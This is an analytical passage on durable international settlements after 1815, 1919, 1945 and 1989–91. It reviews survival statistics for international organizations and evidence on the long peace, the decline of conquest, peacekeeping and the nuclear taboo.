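American output in 1945 was $1,474 billion in 1990 prices, according to Harrison (1998) in *The economics of World War II*. This was about 52 per cent of the total for the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Soviet Union, Germany, Austria and Japan, up from about 35 per cent in 1938. People often say that the United States produced half of the world's output in 1945, but these figures support that share only for the main belligerents.

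*The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (Maddison 2003) puts the American share of world output at 18.9 per cent in 1913 and 27.3 per cent in 1950, but gives no figure for 1945. We can estimate the 1945 share roughly because Harrison's figure for American output in that year is close to Maddison's for 1950. The United States could have produced half of world output in 1945 only if all other countries together produced just 38 per cent of what they did in 1950, which is hard to believe. If they produced between two-thirds and four-fifths of their 1950 output, the American share was between 32 and 36 per cent.

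In 1820, the nearest year to 1815 that Maddison covers, Britain produced 5.2 per cent of world output, France 5.1 per cent and the area of the later Soviet Union 5.4 per cent. Britain's advantages were its navy, finance and early industry. After the Cold War the American share of world output was smaller than in 1945. Maddison puts it at 21.4 per cent in 2001, and the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018) gives 26 per cent for 1990, but the two series are not comparable. The American lead over its main rival still grew, because the former Soviet area's share fell from 9.4 per cent in 1973 to 3.6 per cent in 2001.

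| | 1815 | 1919 | 1945 | 1989–91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Britain, France and Russia similar in output; Britain ahead at sea | US had 19% of world output in 1913, the next country 9% | US had about a third of world output | US had a fifth to a quarter; its rival was collapsing |
| Plans before the fighting ended | Alliance treaty of 1814 | National drafts, but no agreed text | Charter signed before Japan surrendered | None |
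| The defeated | Indemnity and occupation, then readmitted in 1818 | Lost territory, owed reparations, outside the League until 1926 | Occupied and rebuilt; Germany divided | No occupation or reparations |
| Leading powers | All five took part by 1818 | US never joined; Germany and the Soviet Union joined late and left | All five main victors joined | Russia joined world bodies, but not NATO |
| Enforcement promised | Troops against a new French attack | Automatic trade sanctions | Sanctions and force, subject to the veto | Arms inspections; NATO's guarantee to its members |
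| How long the core held | 39 years without war between great powers | Under 20 years | UN and IMF still operating; par values until the 1970s | Arms treaty with Russia until 2007; larger NATO and EU still operating |

### Catastrophe, dominance and preparation

A catastrophe gives governments a strong reason to try something new, but the record does not suggest that it makes the result last. The First World War killed perhaps 15 to 20 million people, several times as many as the Napoleonic Wars, but the settlement of 1919 lasted about half as long as that of 1815. The memory of the war made the 1919 settlement harder to enforce, because British and French voters dreaded another war. The Cold War ended with very little fighting, and some of the changes its end brought have lasted more than thirty years.

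Dominance by one power explains the differences little better. No country was far ahead in output in 1815. In 1919 the United States already had more than twice the output of any other country, yet it stayed out of the League. Its lead was larger in 1945, as Ikenberry stresses, but the Senate had not rejected the League for lack of American power. A dominant state can support a settlement only if it has enough domestic political support to join.

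Preparation does not explain all the cases either. Officials had been drafting plans for the League since 1917, while nobody prepared for 1989–91. The difference between 1919 and 1945 was that in 1945 the main governments had agreed on a text, and the US Senate had approved it, before the war ended. Such early agreement may matter most when governments have to build new institutions, whereas in 1990 they could use existing ones.

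The idea that a settlement lasts when every power strong enough to wreck it has a place in it fits the cases better. France gained a place soon after 1815. In 1919 Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States were all outside the settlement. The main victors of 1945 all had vetoes, and Germany and Japan could not wreck the settlement. After 1991 Russia was only partly included, and the settlement broke down there. But this explanation is easy to propose after seeing the results, and it does not show whether leaving Russia out of NATO caused the breakdown.

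Four cases are too few to show which features make a settlement last. Suppose each settlement either lasted or did not, and each feature was either present or absent. A feature with no influence, and an even chance of being present in each case, has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four outcomes. A researcher who tries sixteen such features will, on average, find one perfect match by luck.

The earlier settlements also influenced the later ones. UN Geneva notes that the League's Council resembled the old Concert, and people saw the resemblance in 1919. The Belgian foreign minister, Paul Hymans, told the British delegate Robert Cecil that Cecil's plan would be "a revival of the Holy Alliance of unhallowed memory", meaning the conservative pact of 1815. The League's failure shaped the UN, and the settlement of 1989–91 largely extended the one made after 1945. Nuclear weapons existed only in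 the two later periods, and they may explain much of the peace between great powers since 1945.

### Does it take a general war?

Plesch and Weiss ask whether the next generation of international organizations must also come out of a tragedy. They concede that reform has usually taken one, but answer that people can learn without it. They offer thin support for this, comparing the international order to DNA, which scientists once thought could not change within a living creature. In *Rethinking Global Governance and the UN's Founding*, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Weiss is gloomier. Weiss sees no evidence that climate change, the pandemic or the danger of a third world war will bring another moment like 1815, 1918 or 1945, and doubts that governments could agree even on the existing Charter today.

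Weiss's list leaves out 1989–91, the best evidence that a general war is not always necessary. In those years governments made large changes to Europe's security arrangements without one, though they relied heavily on institutions built after 1945. Governments have also founded narrower bodies in peacetime, including the Hague court of arbitration in 1899 and the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. But both times they created a worldwide organization to keep the peace, they did so during or just after a world war.

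## Statistical studies of how long international organizations survive

Four settlements are too few to separate the features that matter from those that coincide by luck, but there are hundreds of individual organizations to compare. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra 2020) cites a count of 561 organizations that governments have founded since 1815, of which 218 had ended by 2015. With this many, researchers can study whether organizations with large staffs, many members or flexible rules tend to last longer. Nearly all of this work measures legal survival, because nobody has yearly data on the vitality of so many organizations.

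### How survival analysis works

The 218 organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average. This average doesn't show how long a new organization can expect to last, because it leaves out the 343 that were still going. An organization that began in 1945 and still existed in 2015 had lasted at least 70 years, and nobody knows how much longer it will last. Statisticians call such cases censored.

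Survival analysis includes censored cases for as long as there are data on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 organizations start work and four end in their first year, so 96 per cent survive it. Another six are so new that their data stop after that year. Of the remaining 90, nine end in their second year, so 90 per cent survive it. The estimated chance of surviving both years is 0.96 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent. Using this method, Debre and Dijkstra found that half of the organizations in their sample would last about 65 years.

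The share that end in a given year, out of those that could, is called the hazard. Most of the studies use a Cox model, which compares organizations of the same age:

hazard = baseline hazard at that age × e^(coefficient × trait)

For a trait coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the hazard ratio is e raised to the coefficient. A ratio of 2 means organizations with the trait are twice as likely to end in a given year as similar ones without it, and a ratio of 1 means the trait makes no difference.

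### Which organizations end, and when

An international organization can end without having failed. Governments formally dissolved 58 of the 218 organizations and let 48 lapse through inactivity, but they replaced 61 with successors and merged 40 into other bodies. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) excludes replacements and mergers, and counts only 136 deaths among 532 organizations.

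Endings of all kinds among international organizations cluster around major upheavals. About 19 per cent of existing organizations ended in the 1910s, 25 per cent in the 1930s and 29 per cent in the 1940s, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s. The share rose again to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. The wars that gave governments a chance to found new institutions therefore also ended many old ones.

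European organizations were about seven times as likely to end as worldwide ones, and African and American organizations about six times as likely. This is partly because political shocks were often regional. Europe was at the centre of both world wars, and about 60 per cent of African organizations ended in the 1960s as colonies became independent. The exact ratios are very uncertain because few worldwide organizations have ended. When von Borzyskowski and Vabulas ran a similar model on newer data, the ratio for Europe was 8.5, with a margin of error from no difference to more than seventy times the risk.

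Security organizations had the highest risk of ending and technical ones a low risk. This makes sense, because an alliance may have no purpose once the threat has gone, whereas somebody still has to set the rules for international post. However, the result for security is statistically clear only if an organization with a successor counts as surviving. Of the 47 organizations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 31 survived it, and the survivors had on average twice as many members as those that ended. Fourteen of them still exist, including the bodies that coordinate post and telecommunications.

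The risk of ending falls during an organization's first few decades and levels off after 40 or 50 years. The theory of increasing returns predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if some organizations were fragile from the start. Suppose half of all organizations have a 10 per cent chance of ending each year and the other half a 1 per cent chance, and that neither figure changes. The average risk is 5.5 per cent in the first year. After twenty years most of the fragile ones have ended, so the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2 per cent, although no organization has become safer.

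### Staff, voting and flexible rules

Debre and Dijkstra followed 150 organizations from their founding until they ended or until 2014. By then 36 had died. Governments had replaced another 16, including GATT, and merged nine into other bodies. The remaining 89 were still operating.

The clearest predictor of survival was a secretariat with more than 50 permanent staff. In the model that tests this trait by itself, the coefficient is −2.31, which gives a hazard ratio of about 0.10. In any given year, an organization with a large staff was about a tenth as likely to die as a similar one with a small staff. If an organization with a small staff had a constant 2 per cent chance of dying each year, it would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. At a tenth of that risk, the chance would be 90 per cent. The main models start in 1945. The association is weaker in a model that goes back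 to 1815, where the hazard ratio is about 0.23.

This result depends on very few cases, because only four large organizations in the sample died:

- the League of Nations
- the Rhineland Commission, which oversaw the occupation of western Germany after the First World War
- Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization
- the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, which lost out to UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, as computing changed

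The data on staff are also incomplete, with exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organizations. Most of the missing numbers are for organizations that failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organization as small when descriptions gave no sign of a sizeable staff. If some of these failed organizations were actually large, the benefit of a large staff is smaller than it looks. Debre and Dijkstra also added six prominent organizations to their random sample by hand, including the UN, the IMF and NATO. All six still existed, which biases the comparison slightly further in favour of large organizations.

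Flexible rules did not have the benefit that theorists of institutional design expected. The table gives the hazard ratios for death, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Trait | Hazard ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 staff | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.46 |
| Withdrawal clause | 1.10 | 0.39 to 3.1 |
| Amendment or expiry clause | 0.75 | 0.25 to 2.2 |
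| Loosely worded mandate | 0.39 | 0.13 to 1.1 |

A combined score for flexibility had no clear effect either, but this is weak evidence that flexibility makes no difference. The estimates are consistent with a withdrawal clause cutting an organization's risk of death by 60 per cent, tripling it, or anything in between. Only about a quarter of the organizations lack such a clause, so there are few to compare with the rest. The evidence that a loosely worded mandate helps is close to clear, and it fits the history of the IMF, whose broad purposes let it carry on after fixed exchange rates collapsed.

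Majority voting is the exception, because its effect changes with an organization's age. Organizations that voted by majority were more likely to die than others until about age thirteen, and less likely after that. The coefficient is 4.96 − 1.93 × ln(age), which gives a hazard ratio of about 6.4 at age five, 1 at thirteen and 0.2 at thirty.

Debre and Dijkstra broadly agree in their discussion, and put the change at roughly ten years. But they also describe 4.96 as the average effect over the whole period, which is a mistake. In a model of this kind, it is the effect at age one, where the logarithm is zero. The difference over the whole period was small. Twelve of the 60 organizations with majority voting died (20 per cent), compared with 24 of the other 90 (27 per cent). Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions take time to form and then help to prevent deadlock, but this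 is a guess, because only twelve organizations with majority voting died.

Different traits predicted replacement. Governments were more likely to replace an organization when its members voted very differently from one another at the UN, and less likely when it had strong institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes. GATT fits the first finding, since its members disagreed about what trade rules should cover before they replaced it with the WTO.

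Wars between members, falling incomes, the balance of power among members and their level of democracy had no clear effect on an organization's risk of death in this sample. Most of the models leave out the years before 1945, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the peaks in the 1930s and 1940s. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's longer series, the risk of death was about nine times as high during the First World War as in other years, and about twice as high during the Second World War, though the second estimate has a wide margin of error.

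### Why the studies disagree about membership

In the count of 561 organizations, those with more members were less likely to end, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas got the same result. Theorists of cooperation have usually argued that small groups find it easier to agree. Even if that is true, organizations with many members may last longer because they have more possible sources of money and are more likely to remain useful to some members in a crisis.

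Debre and Dijkstra, however, found no clear effect of membership. Their small sample is a better explanation for this than their controlling for staff. With only 36 deaths, their results are compatible with a doubling of membership halving the risk of death or raising it by more than half. Controlling for staff could hide an effect if large memberships help mainly by paying for large secretariats, but membership has no clear effect even in their models that leave staff out.

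The studies also count members at different times. The study of 561 organizations used the last recorded number for each. Healthy organizations attract members over time and failing ones lose them, so a large membership at the end may be a result of success. The other two studies used yearly figures, which reduce this problem but do not remove it, because governments may still join organizations they expect to last. The evidence favours a modest benefit from having many members, but much of that benefit may come from being worldwide and open to all.

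### When a member leaves

Governments announced more than 400 withdrawals from international organizations between 1913 and 2022. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined what happened to those organizations afterwards. In general, a withdrawal did not clearly raise an organization's risk of death in the following year. Only about 7 per cent of the organizations that died had ever had a member withdraw. In about 40 per cent of withdrawals, the state later returned.

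The departure of a founding member was more dangerous, with a hazard ratio of about 5.3 and an interval from 1.4 to about 20. Founders may take some of an organization's legitimacy with them, but their departure can also result from a problem that would have ended the organization anyway. The International Tin Council, which tried to keep tin prices stable, lost the United States and Brazil in 1982, when demand for tin was already falling. It failed to stop prices from collapsing in 1985 and closed in 1990. Founders also left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, but the end of the Cold War explains both events.

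Organizations that lost one of their economic powers, by contrast, seemed to become safer. The coefficient is about −37, which would mean that the risk of death fell almost to zero. An estimate this extreme usually arises when the data contain no deaths in the relevant cases, here the year after such an exit, so it can't be taken as the size of an effect. The simple counts are more informative. Of 51 organizations that lost an economic power, 44 survived and five died. Most of the organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011 also survived, although the Tin Council did not. The United States later rejoined six of them, including UNESCO, which it rejoined after a Republican president declared that the agency had reformed.

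The size of a departing member's economy matters more when an organization depends on controlling a market. Australia produced about 30 per cent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. In 1991 it announced that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, which dissolved within a few years. By contrast, the UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the mid-1990s, but it cut staff, reorganized and kept going.

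The effect of several members leaving at once is harder to judge. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft of the same research, that the risk of death tripled when a third of the members left. That result disappeared in the published version, which covers deaths in the year after an exit and drops two organizations. One, the security pact CENTO, lost Turkey, Pakistan and Iran in 1979 and ended the same year. Dropping it was reasonable, since a body that falls below three members counts as dead by definition. But the published estimate still implies that the risk roughly doubles when a third of the members leave, with an interval from about a third of the normal risk to eleven times it. This is too uncertain to show that mass departures are harmless.

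The United States helped found many of the postwar organizations and has the largest economy, so these findings suggest opposite conclusions about its recent exits. There is also little precedent for one country leaving dozens of bodies at once.

### Economic crises and overlapping organizations

The Great Depression was a bad time for international organizations, but more recent economic crises seem to have helped them survive. Among 448 organizations between 1970 and 2014, those whose members suffered more currency, banking and debt crises were less likely to die. The estimated chance of surviving for sixty years was 86 per cent for an organization whose members had no crises, and 97 per cent for one whose members had six or seven a year between them. For economic organizations, the chance rose from 70 to 97 per cent.

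A crisis can remind governments why they need an organization. In the mid-2000s few countries wanted to borrow from the IMF, and some critics proposed closing it. After the 2008 financial crisis, its members greatly increased its resources. However, an organization with more members tends to have more members in crisis, so the number of crises may partly reflect size, even though the model controls for membership. The argument is helped by the fact that the pattern was strong among regional bodies and absent among those with narrow security or technical tasks. The figures also exclude replacements and mergers, and the link between crises and survival is weaker when these count as deaths.

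Competition from similar organizations also appears less dangerous than one might expect. In *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, Reinsberg (2024) scored how closely the subjects and tasks of 534 organizations matched those of others. If one body covers trade and finance and another covers only trade, their subject similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If their task similarity is 0.5, their overlap is 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.35. The average of these scores measures how crowded each organization's field was when it began.

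The estimated chance of survival rose from 57.5 per cent for organizations with the least overlap to 89.7 per cent for those with the most. The effect appeared only where the overlapping organizations had members in common, and mainly where many of those members were powerful states. Reinsberg concludes that such states like having several organizations to choose from, so they can take each issue to the one most likely to give them what they want. If this is right, an organization may survive because it is a convenient alternative, even if it does little to solve the problem it was set up for.

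### Survival as a zombie

All these estimates count a surviving organization as a success, whether it is busy or idle. In Gray's sample of economic organizations, about two in five of the survivors were idle "zombies". Reinsberg reports that 35 of 43 regional economic organizations had been zombies in at least one year, a higher share because it includes those that later recovered.

The causes of survival and vitality may differ. Gray found that organizations did better when they could attract able staff and when their secretariats could make policy without constant approval from members. This is a more demanding condition than employing more than 50 people. Overlap was associated with fewer zombies where powerful states were in control and more where they were not, though these results come from a small number of regional bodies.

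Some zombie organizations revive. The Central American Common Market shrank to very little during the debt crisis of the 1980s, but its members kept it in existence and gave it more authority in the early 1990s. Gray argues that a single interested government can often rescue a failing organization if the organization has competent staff. Keeping an idle organization can therefore be worthwhile, but a high survival rate is poor evidence that international cooperation is doing well.

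### Does a large staff cause survival?

A large secretariat may be a sign that powerful states value an organization, since governments do not assign staff at random. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this but say they take no position on it. The figures could be misleading even if staff size had no effect on survival. Suppose that governments care about 100 organizations, of which 10 per cent will end, and are indifferent to another 100, of which 50 per cent will end. If they give large staffs to 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, 18 per cent of the organizations with large staffs will end, compared with 42 per cent of the rest.

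| | Organizations governments value | Others | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large staff | 80, of which 8 end | 20, of which 10 end | 18 out of 100 |
| Small staff | 20, of which 2 end | 80, of which 40 end | 42 out of 100 |

The organizations with small staffs end more than twice as often, but hiring more people would not have saved any of them. To correct for this, a researcher would have to measure how much governments value each organization, which is hard to do without looking at what they give it.

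Individual cases suggest that a large staff can be both a cause and a result of an organization's survival. GATT started with a small staff and expanded it as trade talks became more important, so its large staff was partly a result of its success. The League and Comecon both had large staffs but failed because they had lost, or never had, the support of states strong enough to keep them going. The International Refugee Organization was also large, but it closed in 1952 because its members had come to want a different refugee policy. Still, staff sometimes help an organization survive. When the United States stopped funding the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency kept operating by persuading other governments to pay more.

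The UN, the IMF and the World Bank had most of the traits that go with survival. They were open to countries in every region, had large staffs, and could make many decisions without unanimity. A forecaster using today's models would have given them good odds in 1945, but would also have been fairly optimistic about the League of Nations in 1920. The League had a large secretariat and members on several continents, though it needed unanimity for most decisions. It lacked the lasting membership of most great powers, which the models measure badly. Great powers may also have given the UN and the IMF staff and money because they already intended to keep these organizations going. The statistics therefore support the view that the three organizations were likely to last, but are much weaker evidence that their design was the reason.

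### Did organizations founded after the war live longer?

Governments founded unusually many organizations in the years after each world war, so if a postwar window made institutions more durable, these organizations should have survived at higher rates than others. According to Reinsberg's figures, governments created about 60 organizations immediately after the Second World War, and about half of them have since died. They created about 90 around the end of the Cold War, of which roughly 70 have survived and fewer than 20 have died.

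This comparison is unfair to the older group, which had about forty more years in which to die. It is better to compare the postwar group with organizations of every period at the same age. The postwar group was between 64 and 69 years old when the data ended in 2014, and half of Debre and Dijkstra's sample would have ended by about age 65. By this rough measure, organizations from the late 1940s were about as durable as others. They may have been slightly less durable, because the 65-year figure counts replacements and mergers as endings and the figure for the postwar group does not.

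None of these studies compares organizations by founding date while holding region, subject and staff constant, as a proper test would. Luck in later events would complicate even that test. Organizations founded after 1918 faced a depression and another world war within about twenty years, whereas those founded after 1945 have not yet faced a war between great powers on that scale. The available figures provide no evidence that being founded just after a war makes an ordinary organization last longer. About thirty contemporaries of the UN, the Fund and the Bank no longer exist, which is partly why these three stand out.

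## Measured effects on war, conquest, nuclear use and trade

The UN, the IMF and the trade system have lasted longer than many other institutions of their time, but an institution can survive for decades without changing what states do. To measure its effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. This is much easier for trade, where they can compare thousands of pairs of countries, than for war between great powers, where they have only one world to observe.

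### The long peace

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since 1945 the "long peace", because the great powers had stopped fighting one another. Chinese and American troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but there has been no war like the world wars since 1945. People who credit the UN, American alliances or nuclear weapons with this peace assume that it was more than luck.

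Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested that assumption on 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The test uses a model that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, developed in the 1940s. In this model wars start at random, at an average rate that never changes, and their sizes follow a power law:

probability of a war with x battle deaths ∝ x^(−α)

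Clauset estimated a power-law exponent (α) of 1.53 for the sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. At that value, about thirty of every hundred wars above a given size are at least ten times that size. A few enormous wars therefore account for most of the deaths, and long quiet periods are normal even if the risk stays the same.

Large wars became less frequent after 1939, but chance could explain the decline. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter of wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could produce such a lull, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the year in which each war began and drawing its size at random from the historical sizes. About 62 per cent of the simulations contained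 a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about a hundred more years before it could be distinguished from chance.

The 62 per cent figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it is, because it counts a quiet period anywhere in the record. The atomic bomb and the UN, among other things, gave people reason to expect a change in 1945 in particular. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random across the 181 years, about 8.5 would have begun after 1939. The chance of five or fewer would be about one in ten, which is suggestive but doesn't rule out luck.

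Clauset's result also doesn't rule out a real change. Large wars became half as frequent, and the record is consistent with postwar institutions having caused this. There have been so few large wars that the test could detect only a bigger or longer change. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need fewer years of data to settle the question. Clauset also suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, in which case the worldwide totals would hide a real change.

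The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion from a longer record. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he counted an average of two systemic wars (wars on the scale of the world wars) per century over the past five centuries, or a chance of about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of going seventy years without one is 0.98^70, or about 24 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only after about 150 years. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller tried several other measures of war and found no long-term decline in any of them. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war?* reports that the chance of a small war growing into a very large one had not fallen either.

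*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists several studies that looked for the date at which the pattern of wars changed most. They suggest 1950 or 1965 for wars between states, but one also found possible dates in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. Even a firm date of 1950 would not show that the UN caused the change, since nuclear weapons and NATO appeared at about the same time.

### The decline of conquest

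Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use force against another state's territory or independence. This rule's effect is easier to study than the settlement's effect on great-power war, because conquest used to be common. Mark Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) examined territorial wars since 1648. About 80 per cent of those before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with about 30 per cent of those since.

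Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts a state as dead when it loses control of its foreign policy to another state, even if its borders stay the same. By this definition, 66 of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, 50 of them violently. Almost none of the violent deaths came after 1945. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal classes the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, but notes that the United States wanted to replace their governments, not to take their land.

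Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro give the most detailed figures on land in *The Internationalists* (2017).

| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Territory taken per year | 295,486 sq km | 14,950 sq km |
| Chance that a given state loses territory to conquest in a year | 1.33% | 0.17% |

At the earlier rate, a state could expect to lose territory about once every 75 years, and at the later rate about once every 590 years. Part of the decline is probably due to the end of colonial expansion, since empires had little unclaimed land left to take by the 1920s.

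Scholars disagree about why conquest declined. Hathaway and Shapiro credit the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, and point out that the victors of the Second World War reversed most of the conquests made after the pact. If they are right, the Charter strengthened a rule that already existed. Fazal stresses American support for the norm against conquest, which goes back at least to Woodrow Wilson. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, shows that nineteenth-century empires sometimes refrained from conquest, and questions whether the postwar order produced the norm at all. Timing alone cannot identify the cause, because conquest became rare only after 1945, when the Charter, American dominance and nuclear weapons were all in place.

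*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that attempts to take over whole states had become rare, but attempts to seize parts of states were far more common than researchers had thought. Earlier studies, which had less complete data on attempts, had concluded that conquest almost stopped after 1975. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it. Altman's book *Taking Territory*, announced in May 2026, extends this argument (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026).

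Many of the seized areas are worth very little. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither the areas' material value nor the ethnicity of their residents explains most of the seizures. They argue that people often seize land to be seen seizing it, and that officers sometimes do so to advance their careers.

If governments obeyed the norm because they thought conquest was wrong, small seizures should have declined along with large ones, since both break the same rule. They did not, which suggests that attackers mainly want to avoid a strong response. But the norm could matter by making a strong response more likely, as it may have done when a large coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991. There is good evidence that large conquests declined, but weaker evidence that the Charter's rule was the main cause.

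Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the most serious challenge to the norm against conquest since 1945, because Russia tried to take control of a whole country. In September 2022 it claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. The General Assembly declared this invalid by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. In February 2025 a resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity and calling on Russia to withdraw passed by only 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. The texts differed, so the votes do not precisely measure support for the norm, but the change in the American position is important.

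RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) argues that other powers will be more tempted to attack if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other governments recognize the transfer. This is plausible but hard to test. The United States recognized Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. Those cases are a poor guide to the effects of recognizing Russia's gains, because Ukraine is much larger than either territory and its attacker is a permanent member of the Security Council.

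### Does peacekeeping keep the peace?

Peacekeeping gives researchers many more cases to compare. The main difficulty is that the UN does not choose at random where to send peacekeepers. Suppose, with invented figures, that fighting resumes after 60 per cent of difficult ceasefires and 20 per cent of easy ones without peacekeepers, and after 40 and 10 per cent with them. If the UN sends missions to 80 difficult cases and 20 easy ones, fighting resumes in 34 of the 100. If 20 difficult cases and 80 easy ones get no mission, it resumes in only 28. The missions would look harmful even though they helped in both kinds of case.

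In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 1999 and found that missions tend to go where peace is harder to keep. After accounting for this difficulty, Fortna found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another war by more than half. Interviews with former fighters and officials in Mozambique, Sierra Leone and Bangladesh suggested that peacekeepers did this by reassuring each side about the other's intentions, keeping accidents from escalating, and making it harder for a government to shut its former enemies out of politics.

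Fortna could adjust only for differences recorded in the data. In *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (2008), Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti compared each case that had a UN mission with similar cases that did not, and dropped cases with no good match. Like Fortna, they found that missions sent after a civil war made peace last longer. They found no effect on how soon a war ended when the UN arrived during the fighting. The finding about missions sent after a war is more convincing because two methods support it.

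Later research measured the size of missions as well as their presence. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, used monthly figures for African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian killings a month with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000. In *Beyond Keeping Peace* (2014) they estimated that 10,000 troops reduce battle deaths by more than 70 per cent. Unarmed observers had no such benefit, which makes sense if troops reduce deaths by physically separating armies and guarding civilians.

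Hultman and colleagues used monthly figures, so they could account for earlier violence and check whether troop numbers changed before deaths did. But the UN takes months to assemble a large force, and by then the fighting may already be dying down. Governments also have to consent to most missions, and those that do may already want peace. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the direction of the effect. They also provide little evidence about wars between states, which the Charter's drafters mainly wanted to prevent.

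### A nuclear taboo or deterrence?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that this is partly because leaders came to see using nuclear weapons as wrong. Deterrence, the fear of retaliation, can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Korea and China in the early 1950s, North Vietnam in the 1960s or Iraq in 1991, none of which could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time.

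Tannenwald's best evidence comes from officials who disliked the restriction. In March 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. It annoyed them that the public and American allies regarded the bomb as different from other weapons. In 1945, American leaders had hardly debated whether using the bomb was wrong. Tannenwald thinks the restriction began as political pressure from outside and that later leaders came to accept it themselves.

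But leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. In Korea the United States had few bombs to spare, saw few suitable targets, and feared a war with the Soviet Union, which had its own bombs by then. A nuclear attack on North Vietnam might have drawn in China or the Soviet Union. Iraq in 1991 supports Tannenwald's argument better, because Moscow was not going to fight for Iraq. But the United States could win that war easily with conventional weapons, so leaders had little reason to consider nuclear ones.

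The same ambiguity appeared in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine. Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons but did not. Ukraine has none, so it could not have retaliated in kind, but American officials had warned Russia of catastrophic consequences if it used them, so deterrence might still explain Russia's restraint.

Survey experiments can also separate moral objections from practical ones, because researchers can change one detail of a story and keep the rest the same. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave about 750 Americans a mock news article about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and both would kill the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear strike. This rose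 to 39 per cent when the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance of success, and to 51 per cent when it had a 45 per cent chance. Approval was higher still among people who read that the president had already ordered a nuclear strike.

This is hard to reconcile with a strict taboo, under which people would reject nuclear use whatever its advantages. Opponents of the nuclear strike mostly worried that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies. Still, most people avoided nuclear weapons when conventional ones would work equally well.

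Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used a survey to recreate the choice Truman faced in 1945. In the story respondents read, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States declares war, and its invasion stalls. The president can march on Tehran, in which case 20,000 American soldiers would die, or try to shock Iran into surrendering by dropping a nuclear bomb on its second-largest city. About 780 people took part, each reading only one version of the story.

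When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred using it to the invasion. When it would kill two million, 48 per cent did, but about 60 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this last result was the study's "most shocking finding". In another version, where conventional bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, about 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. The gap between 56 and 67 per cent roughly measures people's dislike of nuclear weapons, as distinct from their dislike of killing civilians. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports that support for nuclear use stayed strong even when a diplomatic settlement was available.

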